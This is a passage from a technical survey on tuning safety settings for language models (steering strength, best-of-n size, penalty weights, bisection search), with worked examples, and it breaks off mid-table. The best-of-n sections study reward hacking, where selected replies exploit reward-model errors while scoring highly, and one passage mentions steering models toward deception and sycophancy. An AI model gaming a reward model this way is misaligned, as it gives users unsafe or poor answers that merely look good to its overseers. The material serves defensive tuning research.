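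Differences between training runs might have produced the bend. Each weight appears to have had a single run, and in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, two versions of a model about twice this size differed by nine points in harmful compliance because of the seed alone. The choice of prompts is an unlikely cause, since the standard error of a rate measured on 3,000 prompts is at most 0.9 points. If the true curve were flat from 30 to 50, the run at 30 would still be the best of the four runs in that range one time in four, so the order of the results is weak evidence of a bend. Repeating the runs at 30 and 40 a few times would be more useful than trying a ninth weight.

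A second sweep by Nguyen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They varied how heavily training emphasises pairs in which the preferred reply is safe and the other is unsafe, using six settings from 0 to 1. Results were best at 0.2, declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5, and collapsed on both helpfulness and harmlessness at 0.6 and 1.0. If the five settings from 0.2 upwards were equally good, they would fall in exactly descending order by chance only once in 120 times.

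### Steering strength

Steering has no comparable guarantee, even in theory, because strong steering can put the model in internal states that never occurred in training. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including deception, neuroticism, vegan advocacy and double spacing, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As strength increased, trait expression generally rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at high strengths.

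The study used 1,000 prompts per behaviour and 50,000 replies in total. Even if that total covers twenty strengths, each strength's average over all behaviours uses 2,500 replies and has a standard error of at most about one point, so the choice of prompts probably didn't cause the bend. Bas and Novak report no repeated runs. For the vegan persona, they varied the number of example prompts used to compute the direction, and directions computed from few examples peaked at lower strengths than those computed from many. A developer who recomputes the direction may therefore need to find the peak again.

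The average also hides differences between behaviours. Some formatting traits kept improving as the strength rose, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner than personas. Averaging single-peaked curves that peak at different strengths can produce a curve that resembles none of them. Bas and Novak's results give a developer good reason to expect a bend, but don't show where it will be for a particular behaviour.

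The closest measurement for safety is in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, where refusals rise with steering strength, peak at about 0.3 to 0.5, and then collapse. This happened in two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on three sets of 200, 572 and 754 unsafe prompts. At the chosen strength, refusal rates ranged from 40% to 95% depending on the model and the prompts. Even the lowest rate is more than twenty standard errors above zero, so the choice of prompts can't explain the collapse. The paper shows the strengths it tested only in a plot and reports no repeated runs. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeating a run with the same direction would have changed little.

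How the experiment counted refusals is a bigger problem. Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers recognised refusals by set phrases, which garbled text doesn't contain. When they steered the 1.7-billion-parameter model in a random direction, its refusal rate on the set of 572 prompts fell from 42% to 0.3%, which they attributed to general disruption of the model. The collapse at high strengths may have the same cause. If so, the model could become useless while harmful compliance h(t) stays low throughout, because garbled answers don't help anyone cause harm. Over-refusal isn't monotone either. On one set of safe prompts, the larger model's refusal rate peaked at about 52%.

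### Why steering bends the curve

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. They compute the steering direction from two sets of texts, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. For each token, M is its average log-probability after texts in the first set minus its average log-probability after texts in the second. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

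As α grows, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average M of all tokens. That average also rises, because probability shifts towards tokens with a high M, and it eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise to a single peak and then decline. An invented example with three possible first tokens shows this.

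| Strength α | "Danger" (M = 2) | "Sorry" (M = 1) | "Sure" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

If the judge counts only replies that contain "Sorry", the measured refusal rate rises and then falls. If it counts any sign of alarm, the rate is the sum of the first two columns, which rises steadily from 10% to 97%. In the simplified model, the total probability of all tokens belonging to the target concept rises steadily along an S-shaped curve. Bas and Novak found a peak instead, but their judge scored whole replies from a real model, and those replies can become incoherent.

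Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven real models and mostly found the S-shaped rise. In some cases, the replies degenerated into mostly punctuation at certain strengths. Each point on these curves is based on 32 replies to each of 12 prompts. The standard error is at most 2.6 points if the replies are independent, but could reach 14 points if all replies to the same prompt agree, so small dips in the curves are weak evidence of a real drop.

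Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in real transformers, the design behind today's language models, a direction added at extreme strength outweighs the rest of the internal state, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The model then refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, whether high or low. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At strengths near zero, this damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage.

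They advise restricting the range before searching. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the model still works, before its output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. Within that range, the developer looks for the strength that gives the most of the desired behaviour while keeping the loss of quality below a set limit. The first step is easy because measuring prediction errors on ordinary text requires neither harmful prompts nor a judge. But the behaviour may peak well before the model breaks down, so the curve can still rise and then fall within the restricted range.

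In the theory, the peaks also vary with the prompt. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, argue that the best strength changes with every token. Their method weakens the steering whenever it favours a token to which the unsteered model assigns too low a probability. A single fixed strength is therefore a compromise across prompts and tokens, and averaging over prompts can flatten a peak or leave several peaks.

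### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n sampling the bend comes from the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* contains a theorem about its shape. Rank the replies that the model might write to a request by their reward-model scores, and let u be a reply's position in this ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of n replies has a position with density n uⁿ⁻¹, which moves towards 1 as n grows. If R(u) is the average true quality of replies at position u, the expected quality of the selected reply is

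f(n) = ∫₀¹ R(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

According to the theorem, f is either monotone or has exactly one turning point, which may be a peak or a trough. The theorem places two conditions on the selection method. First, turning up the control must shift probability towards higher-scoring replies, meaning that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u. Second, the relative change in the density for a tiny increase in the control must also increase with u. Best-of-n satisfies both. True quality only has to be bounded, and the paper shifts its scale so that it is never negative.

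That last condition is too weak, as a counterexample shows. Suppose plain refusals fill the bottom half of the reward model's ranking, unsafe answers run from there to position 0.95, safe and helpful answers run from 0.95 to 0.99, and unsafe answers that exploit the reward model's errors fill the rest. Let R be 1 for safe replies and 0 for unsafe ones. The probability of returning a safe reply is 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ. It is 54% for n = 1, 21% for n = 5, 54% again for n = 40 and 13% for n = 200, so the curve changes direction twice.

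The error is in how the proof uses a classical result on sign changes. That result applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with the control. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if R itself turns at most once. Suppose R rises up to some position c and falls after it. Integration by parts gives the slope of f as

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ R′(u) (−ln u) uⁿ du

Dividing by cⁿ doesn't change the sign and turns uⁿ into (u/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for positions below c, where R′ is positive, and grows for positions above c, where R′ is negative. The slope can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. If R falls and then rises, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

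A developer can check this condition by having a trusted judge score a few hundred replies from across the ranking and plotting quality against position. The paper's experiments with trained reward models used 800 prompts, 12,600 replies per prompt, and four training seeds for each type of reward model. In some of these runs, true quality rose and then fell as n grew, and sampling noise is an unlikely cause with so many replies. The paper uses the single turning point to choose n with a procedure called HedgeTune, which the next section covers.

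### How much each shape helps

Cheshire and colleagues calculate how much each shape assumption helps when a developer must sort K settings into those above a limit and those below it. The developer can draw T samples in total and decides after each one which setting to sample next. Each sample is a number between 0 and 1, such as the score of one judged reply. The error is the largest distance between the limit and the true average of any wrongly sorted setting, or zero if every setting is sorted correctly. For each shape, Cheshire and colleagues find how the best possible method's average error on the hardest curve of that shape grows with K and shrinks with T.

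The table gives these rates with K = 11 and T = 1,600, the number of replies to harmful prompts in the shared example. The last column shows how the rate changes if the developer uses a much finer grid with the same number of samples.

| Shape | Rate | K = 11, T = 1,600 | From 11 to 1,001 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | √(K log K / T) | 0.128 | 16 times larger |
| Single-peaked | √(K / T) | 0.083 | 9.5 times larger |
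| Monotone | √(log K / T) | 0.039 | 1.7 times larger |
| Concave | √(log log K / T) | 0.023 | 1.5 times larger |

The figures in the third column, such as 12.8 and 3.9 percentage points, aren't predicted errors, because each rate leaves out a constant factor that Cheshire and colleagues don't specify. That factor may differ between shapes, so with only eleven settings even the ranking isn't certain. T counts single replies, not evaluations, so using T = 8 would make every figure about fourteen times too large. The rates also cover the worst case, in which samples vary as much as numbers between 0 and 1 can, but near a limit of 5% they vary less than half as much.

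The rates are more informative about the effect of a finer grid. If the curve is monotone, the developer can divide the range into a thousand settings and need few extra evaluations. If it is only single-peaked, the settings above the limit may form a narrow spike anywhere in the range, and the developer has to sample almost everywhere to find it. A concave curve has no isolated spikes, and once it drops below the limit it keeps falling at least as steeply, so settings far from the crossing are easy to classify as above or below the limit. Real single-peaked curves may be easier than the worst case. Cheshire and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, if sharp, isolated peaks are ruled out, the best setting can be found with an error of order √(log T / T), even when the control can take any value in a range.

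In the shared example, h is monotone, so the developer gets the √(log K / T) rate for the crossing. A method that relies on monotonicity loses this guarantee if h is not monotone.

### Mistaking a bend for a steady rise

Suppose a developer tunes a steering strength so that the model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests. The true refusal rates, which the developer can't see, are as follows.

| Strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
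|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (%) | 60 | 80 | 92 | 94 | 85 | 55 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The developer believes that more steering means more refusal and uses bisection, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it. At 0.5 the model refuses about 55% of the requests, so the developer concludes that the steering is too weak and discards everything from 0.5 down, including the only two settings that work. The tests at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 also fail, and the developer decides that no strength is enough. More prompts wouldn't have helped, because every pass-or-fail verdict was correct and the mistake was to treat each failure as a reason to steer harder.

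Raising a good setting as a precaution can also backfire. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the refusal rate from 92% to 55%.

Testing a few widely spaced settings before the search can prevent this. At strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the true refusal rates are 60%, 94%, 25% and 1%. With only 50 prompts at each strength, the rise from 0 to 0.3 is more than four standard errors, and the drop from 0.3 to 0.6 is nearly ten. The check takes 200 replies, as many as one ordinary evaluation, and the developer can reuse the scores in the search. Three settings would also be enough here. Strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 give rates of 60%, 55% and 1%, which miss the peak but show that the strongest steering produces the fewest refusals.

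The check can reveal a bend but can't rule one out, because it can miss a peak or dip narrower than the gaps between the tested settings. The developer should also read a couple of dozen replies at the highest setting. If the replies are nonsense, the range is too wide and the developer should lower its upper end before searching. If they are coherent answers to harmful requests, raising the control too far is dangerous in itself.

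## Learning many settings from one set of responses

Before planning a search, a developer should check whether one is needed. A single set of labelled responses gives the whole response curve for some controls, and for others it gives an estimate that leaves only a few settings to test.

### Recounting stored scores

The easiest case is a cut-off on a harm classifier's score. The developer runs the classifier on a set of requests, stores the scores, and labels each request as harmful or harmless. The table shows the scores and labels for ten invented requests. The system blocks every request that scores at or above the cut-off, and the model fulfils the rest.

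| Cut-off | Request with this score | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Harmless requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 80 | 0 |
| 0.88 | harmful | 60 | 0 |
| 0.71 | harmful | 40 | 0 |
| 0.64 | harmless | 40 | 20 |
| 0.52 | harmful | 20 | 20 |
| 0.41 | harmless | 20 | 40 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 0 | 40 |
| 0.22 | harmless | 0 | 60 |
| 0.10 | harmless | 0 | 80 |
| 0.05 | harmless | 0 | 100 |

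Moving the cut-off between two neighbouring scores changes nothing, so every possible setting is equivalent to one of these ten rows or to a cut-off above 0.95, which blocks nothing. If the developer accepts up to 20% harmful compliance, the developer would choose 0.52, the highest cut-off that meets the limit. The combined score S is highest at 0.30, with lower peaks at 0.71 and 0.52.

If the control in the shared example were a cut-off, the developer could use all 1,600 harmful prompts at every setting. The standard error at t = 0.6 would be 0.5 points instead of 1.5. The setting 0.5, which breaks the limit, would appear to meet it about 0.1% of the time, and 0.6 would appear to break it about 15% of the time. No way of dividing the prompts among separate evaluations would do as well.

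### Reweighting stored replies

A new steering strength or penalty weight changes what the model writes, so a recount isn't enough. But models at two settings can often write the same replies, only with different probabilities. Suppose a reference model writes reply y with probability p_ref(y), and the model at setting t writes it with probability p_t(y). The developer gives each stored reply the weight w(y) = p_t(y)/p_ref(y). If c(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, then

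Σ p_ref(y) w(y) c(y) = Σ p_t(y) c(y)

so the weighted average over the reference model's replies estimates the harm rate at setting t. A judge has to label each reply only once. For each new setting, the developer needs only the probabilities of the stored replies, which a model can compute faster than it can write new ones.

The method works badly when the two models behave very differently, because a few replies then carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

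n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of replies if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one reply has nearly all the weight. Suppose the developer has 100 replies, five of them refusals, from a model that refuses 5% of the time. The table shows how much the developer can learn from these replies about more cautious settings.

| Refusal rate at the new setting | Weight of each refusal | Weight of each other reply | Effective sample size |
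|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.05 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the developer has only five examples of what the new model would usually write. If some refusals still contain harmful details, five examples are too few to show how often.

Long replies make the problem worse, because a reply's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose steering typically changes each token's log-probability by 0.1, up or down, independently of the others. For a reply of 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance 200 × 0.1² = 2. If this logarithm is roughly normally distributed, the effective sample size is e⁻², or 14%, of the number of replies. With changes of 0.2 per token, the effective sample size drops to 0.03% of the number of replies. Reweighting can therefore compare nearby steering strengths but is nearly useless for distant ones.

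### Calculating a penalty weight

A penalty weight normally takes a training run per setting. Reweighting can avoid most of these runs, because a formula gives the ideal model at every weight. In this derivation, r is the reward of a reply, c its cost and τ the limit on the average cost. The training problem is to

maximise E[r] − β × KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where π is the model being trained and π_ref the reference model it starts from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the replies that π writes. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly it holds π near the reference.

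The first step is to replace the limit with a penalty. For any weight λ ≥ 0, define

L(π, λ) = E[r − λc] − β × KL(π, π_ref) + λτ

The next step is to find the model that maximises L for a fixed λ. For a single prompt, let Z be the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's replies, and define a new model by

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into L gives

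L(π, λ) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π_λ) + λτ

The divergence is never negative, so L is highest when π = π_λ. Its highest value is called the dual function:

D(λ) = β log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ

With several prompts, the logarithm is averaged over them.

For any model that meets the limit, the added term λ(τ − E[c]) is zero or positive. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the objective of every permitted model, and the developer looks for the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Differentiating twice gives

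D′(λ) = τ − C(λ) and D″(λ) = Var(c)/β

where C(λ) is the average cost of π_λ, and Var(c) is the variance of the cost among its replies to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Since D″ is the slope of D′, the slope of C is −Var(c)/β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex and the average cost never rises with λ.

D is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where C(λ) = τ. At that weight, λ*, the added term vanishes and π_λ reaches the upper bound, so no permitted model can do better. Choosing the weight therefore means finding where the monotone curve C(λ) crosses τ. If the average cost already meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. If even the lowest-cost replies average more than τ, C(λ) never reaches τ.

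The developer can estimate all of this from the reference model's replies by giving each reply the weight exp((r − λc)/β), dividing by the total weight for its prompt, and using the results to average the costs. In an invented example, β = 1 and one prompt has four equally likely replies: a dangerous answer with r = 3 and c = 2, a partly dangerous one with r = 2 and c = 1, a safe answer with r = 1 and c = 0, and a refusal with r = 0 and c = 0.

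| λ | Average cost C(λ) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

With a cost limit of 0.5, the crossing lies between λ = 1 and λ = 2. Bisection tries 1.5, where the cost is 0.57, then 1.75, where it is 0.45, and converges on λ* = 1.64. Each step takes only arithmetic. The proof also holds when the stored replies stand in for all possible replies, so the estimated curve is monotone too, and noise can move its crossing but can't create a second one.

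### Does training match the prediction?

Huang, Li and colleagues introduced this method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) and compared its predictions with results from trained models. Their reference model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, gives both safe and unsafe answers. It wrote 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and existing reward and cost models scored them. Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost to get a safety score and set the limit as a margin by which the trained model's safety score had to exceed the reference model's. They calculated λ for eight margins, trained a model with each λ and scored its replies to test prompts.

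| Penalty weight λ | Predicted safety margin | Measured margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions are inside the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was safer than predicted. This is good evidence that stored replies can be used to predict the outcome of training. At the three largest weights, though, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so models trained for strict limits may fall slightly short of them. Each weight appears to have had only one training run, and the intervals don't account for differences between runs.

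The same models scored the replies before and after training, so the agreement doesn't show that the cost model measures harm correctly. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. Models trained with larger weights generally won more often on safety and less often on helpfulness, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

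They also prove a limit on the damage from an inaccurate safety model. Let ε be the typical error in the score difference between two replies to the same prompt. With the effective sample size from above, their bound on how far the true margin can fall short is

(1 + √(n/n_eff)) × ε/√2

This is 1.4ε if the new model behaves like the reference, and 3.7ε if 100 replies have an effective sample size of only 5.5. Moving far from the reference therefore increases both the random error and the possible harm from a flawed scoring model.

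The number of replies per prompt matters more here than the number of prompts. In the experiment, the calculated weight λ settled with about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but it came out too large with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because small samples miss rare safe replies. If a model refuses a request 5% of the time, a sample of 20 replies has a 36% chance of containing no refusals, while a sample of 128 almost always contains at least one. When safe replies are missing, reweighting can't lower the estimated cost enough, so the calculation gives a larger λ.

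The small β in this experiment (0.1) makes the problem worse. A reply that scores one point higher than another on r − λc gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. Since the average safety score moved by several points, each prompt's estimate probably depended on one or two of its 128 replies. With more replies, the predictions might have changed.

The method does not require separate scoring models. In a second version, Huang and colleagues trained one model only for helpfulness and another only for safety, and used the changes in each reply's log-probability as its scores. This version did slightly worse, mainly because those changes were inaccurate measures of helpfulness and safety.

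### Using the weight without training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the same calculation to best-of-n sampling. Its method, LARA, calculates λ from stored replies. For each new request, the model writes 20 candidates and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, λ was calculated from 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. To get a cautious λ, LARA resamples the prompts 10,000 times, recalculates λ each time and uses the 97.5th percentile. This takes about two minutes.

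The table shows the results for Llama at several cost limits. The cost model's scale includes negative numbers, and lower means safer.

| Cost limit τ | Chosen λ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The chosen weights met every achievable limit. The required weight λ rises steeply near the lowest cost the model can reach, so a small change in a strict limit can change it tenfold. Interpolating between the paper's rows gives a cost of −4 at a weight of about 0.42, which suggests that the chosen weight of 0.605 is not the smallest that satisfies the limit, although the paper describes it that way. Deliberately choosing a high percentile probably explains part of the gap.

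The paper also treats the calculated λ as exact for best-of-n, which is too strong. The formula describes a model that can write any reply with an adjusted probability and depends on β, whereas best-of-n picks a single winner and doesn't use β at all. A developer can avoid the approximation by finding the winner among each prompt's stored replies at every λ and averaging the winners' costs. This curve is monotone as well. Suppose reply 1 wins at λ₁ and reply 2 wins at a larger weight λ₂. Then

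r₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ r₂ − λ₁c₂ and r₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ r₁ − λ₂c₁

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c can't be higher for the reply chosen at the larger weight. Each stored set should contain as many replies as the system will generate per request. According to the paper, λ comes out too aggressive if the system generates fewer replies than were used to calculate it.

LARA has a proven bound on the error in λ, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers weights from 0 to 1, the part of the bound due to having only 20 replies per prompt is about 345, while the average cost can only range from −1 to 1. Reducing that part of the bound to 0.1 would take about 240 million replies per prompt.

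In a test on 1,024 prompts, scored by separate reward and cost models, LARA's version of best-of-n balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that don't retrain the model. Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, did better than LARA's version. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its scores for best-of-n were nearly the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0.

The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and safety as nearly the same. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's safety ratings improved steadily as λ rose for another method, which adjusts the choice of each token. The penalty may also have reduced features that the cost models count as harm but GPT-4o-mini doesn't. Before relying on a calculated λ, a developer should have a different judge check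 a sample of the winning replies.

### Choosing n from a scored pool

HedgeTune, the procedure in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses stored replies to choose n in best-of-n sampling. The developer collects a pool of replies and scores each one twice, with the cheap reward model that will make the selection and with a trusted but expensive judge. If u is again a reply's position in the reward model's ranking and R(u) the trusted score at that position, the best n satisfies

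∫₀¹ R(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the marginal gain, which is the change in expected quality for a tiny increase in n. This increase moves probability from replies below position e^(−1/n) to replies above it. At the solution, the quality gained above that position equals the quality lost below it. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the pool, finds the solution numerically and rounds it to a whole number.

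For example, suppose a reply's true quality equals its position u, except that the top 5% of replies are worthless because they exploit errors in the reward model. The expected quality of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.62 for n = 4, 0.52 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 50. Setting the slope to zero gives n(n + 1) = 19.5, so n is 3.9, which rounds to 4.

HedgeTune assumes that the quality curve has a single turning point, which isn't always true. But once the pool has scores, computing the expected quality for every n takes almost no extra work, so the developer can plot the whole curve and take its highest point instead of relying on one solution of the equation.

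In a similar experiment from the paper, a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The researchers then reversed the relation between the reward model's score and true quality among the top-ranked replies, and HedgeTune found the peak in true quality. They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n candidates but favours higher scores, to a degree set by a temperature. When the reversal affected the top 5% of replies, choosing the best temperature raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 upwards.

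In the experiments with trained reward models, HedgeTune again found the peak when quality rose and then fell. When the reward model disagreed with true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all. Another reward model supplied the "true" scores, so they cost little, and the researchers used about ten million of them. The paper gives no minimum number of scores for a developer who has to pay people or an expensive judge.

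Best-of-n gives a reply at position u the weight n uⁿ⁻¹, so a random pool of M replies has an effective sample size of roughly M(2n − 1)/n². With a thousand trusted scores, the effective sample size for estimating quality is 190 at n = 10, but only 20 at n = 100. The developer can do better by running the reward model on a large pool and collecting most of the trusted scores from the top of the ranking, as long as the calculation corrects for this uneven sampling.

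### Fixed and adaptive penalties

Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training, raising it when the model's average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Huang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, and that alternating between updating the model and updating λ may not converge. They instead calculate λ beforehand, so they need only one ordinary training run with a fixed reward, which took about 15 hours on a single GPU.

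The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which applies only to average cost above the limit, has an advantage when λ* is unknown. Let J(π) be the objective without any penalty, J* its best value among permitted models and C(π) the average cost of π. The dual function gives

J(π) ≤ J* + λ*(C(π) − τ)

If the fixed weight is larger than λ*, the penalty for breaking the limit always exceeds the possible gain, so the best model under this penalty is the best one that stays within the limit. In the example with four replies, any fixed weight above 1.64 gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 1.33. An ordinary penalty with λ = 3 would lower the average cost to 0.11 and the average reward to 0.87.

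A weight below λ* still breaks the limit, so the developer needs to know roughly how large λ* is. In LARA's results, λ* ranged from zero to 17 on one model, depending on the limit. Choosing a very large weight to be safe may cause the numerical problems that Nguyen and colleagues warned of with large penalties.

It can also make the model too cautious. If training estimates the average cost from small batches of replies, some batches will exceed the limit by chance even when the model meets it. The penalty applies only in those batches, so training settles roughly where the weight times the share of such batches equals λ*. With a weight of ten times λ*, one batch in ten exceeds the limit, and the true average is about 1.3 standard errors of a batch average below the limit.

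The published comparisons don't show which approach is best. Safe RLHF did better than LARA, but LARA doesn't train the model. Huang and colleagues found that their calculated weights gave a better trade-off than Safe RLHF when GPT-4-turbo was the judge. Whichever approach is better, a developer who can do only a few training runs has good reason to calculate λ first. The result can serve as the weight of an ordinary penalty, the minimum for a fixed one, or the starting value for an adaptive one.

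### Trying a setting before training

Reweighting can't reveal replies that the reference model never generated. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) offers a way to generate new replies at untrained values of its control parameter, β. Developers can try many values during generation, so fewer need a training run.

The idea follows from the formula for the ideal model. Without a cost term, a model trained with strength β changes the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). At another strength β′, the exponent is β/β′ times as large, so the model at β′ is proportional to

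π_ref(y) × (π_β(y)/π_ref(y))^(β/β′)

Suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time and the model trained with β = 0.1 refuses it 50% of the time. Training has multiplied the odds of refusal by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. At β′ = 0.05 the exponent is 2, so the odds rise by a factor of 9² = 81, to 9:1, a refusal rate of 90%. At β′ = 0.2 the exponent is one half, so the odds rise by a factor of √9 = 3, to 1:3, a refusal rate of 25%.

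The same algebra works for the penalty weight λ. If a developer trains one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, both with the same β, the ideal model at any weight between them is proportional to π₀^(1−λ) × π₁^λ. The developer can then use these two training runs instead of a separate run for each weight.

The software combines the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which is an approximation. The exact probability of the next token depends on every way the reply could continue, and there are too many to add up. Running two models at once also takes more compute per reply. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate their output by gradually removing noise.

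These trials save training runs, but they still use evaluations because a judge has to label new replies at each setting. The developer in the shared example could use six of the eight evaluations to try settings this way, train a model at the most promising setting, and use the other two evaluations to test that model on fresh prompts.

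## Finding where a steadily falling harm rate meets a limit

When the developer can't choose a setting from stored responses, they have to evaluate settings one at a time. If harmful compliance only falls as t increases, a fail suggests that the right setting is higher, and a pass suggests that it is this one or lower.

### Bisection

Bisection halves the remaining range with every test, so ten tests can find one setting among a thousand if every result is correct.

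Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used bisection to set steering strength. They compared several ways of steering a model towards traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Strong steering makes replies less coherent, so a fair comparison requires setting each method's strength to give the same coherence. They searched strengths between 0 and 10. At each strength they tried, they collected ten replies to each of 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies for coherence from 0 to 100. If the average was above the target, for instance 80, they kept the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. They stopped when the range was narrower than 0.01, if not earlier. To estimate the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80, they interpolated between the results just above and below it.

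Coherence was a sensible measure to bisect on because it kept falling as strength increased. The trait score would have reversed direction at very high strengths, where some of their methods lost both coherence and the trait.

The procedure does not account for noise. Shrinking the range from 10 to below 0.01 takes ten halvings. Suppose coherence falls by nine points per unit of strength and the average of 200 scores has a standard error of 1.4 points (both figures are invented). After six halvings, the range is 0.16 wide and coherence changes by only 1.4 points across it, so chance largely determines which half is kept in the last four. This does little damage to the comparison, because the procedure is likely to keep the wrong half only when the measured coherence is already close to the target.

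A near miss matters more to a developer with a firm limit. In the shared example, there are eleven candidates for the lowest setting that meets the 5% limit, and the developer tests 0.5 first. The true rate there is 7%, but about one time in six the setting seems to pass. When it does, the developer discards everything from 0.6 up. Tests at 0.2 and 0.4 correctly fail, which leaves only 0.5. The developer still has five evaluations left, but bisection doesn't return to discarded settings, so it can't recover 0.6.

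If 0.5 correctly fails, the developer goes on to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Over all possible results, the search has about a 57% chance of ending at 0.6. Since it never needs more than four tests, the developer can run two evaluations (400 prompts) for each, which raises that chance to 67%.

### Keeping a weight on every candidate

Probabilistic bisection gives each candidate setting a weight that reflects how well the results so far support it, and never discards a candidate. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the procedure for a control that can take any value in a range, and it works in much the same way on a list of settings. The developer adds up the weights from the lowest setting upwards and tests the median, the setting at which the running total reaches half. The developer then increases the weights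 on the tested setting and everything below it if it passes, or on everything above it if it fails, and repeats the process.

The size of the increase depends on how reliable the results are. If a result is right with probability 0.8, it is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the developer multiplies the favoured weights by 4 and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose all eleven settings start with a weight of 1, and the first evaluation at 0.5 gives a false pass. The table shows the weight of each individual setting after every result.

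| Result | Each of 0 to 0.3 | Each of 0.4 and 0.5 | Each of 0.6 to 1.0 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
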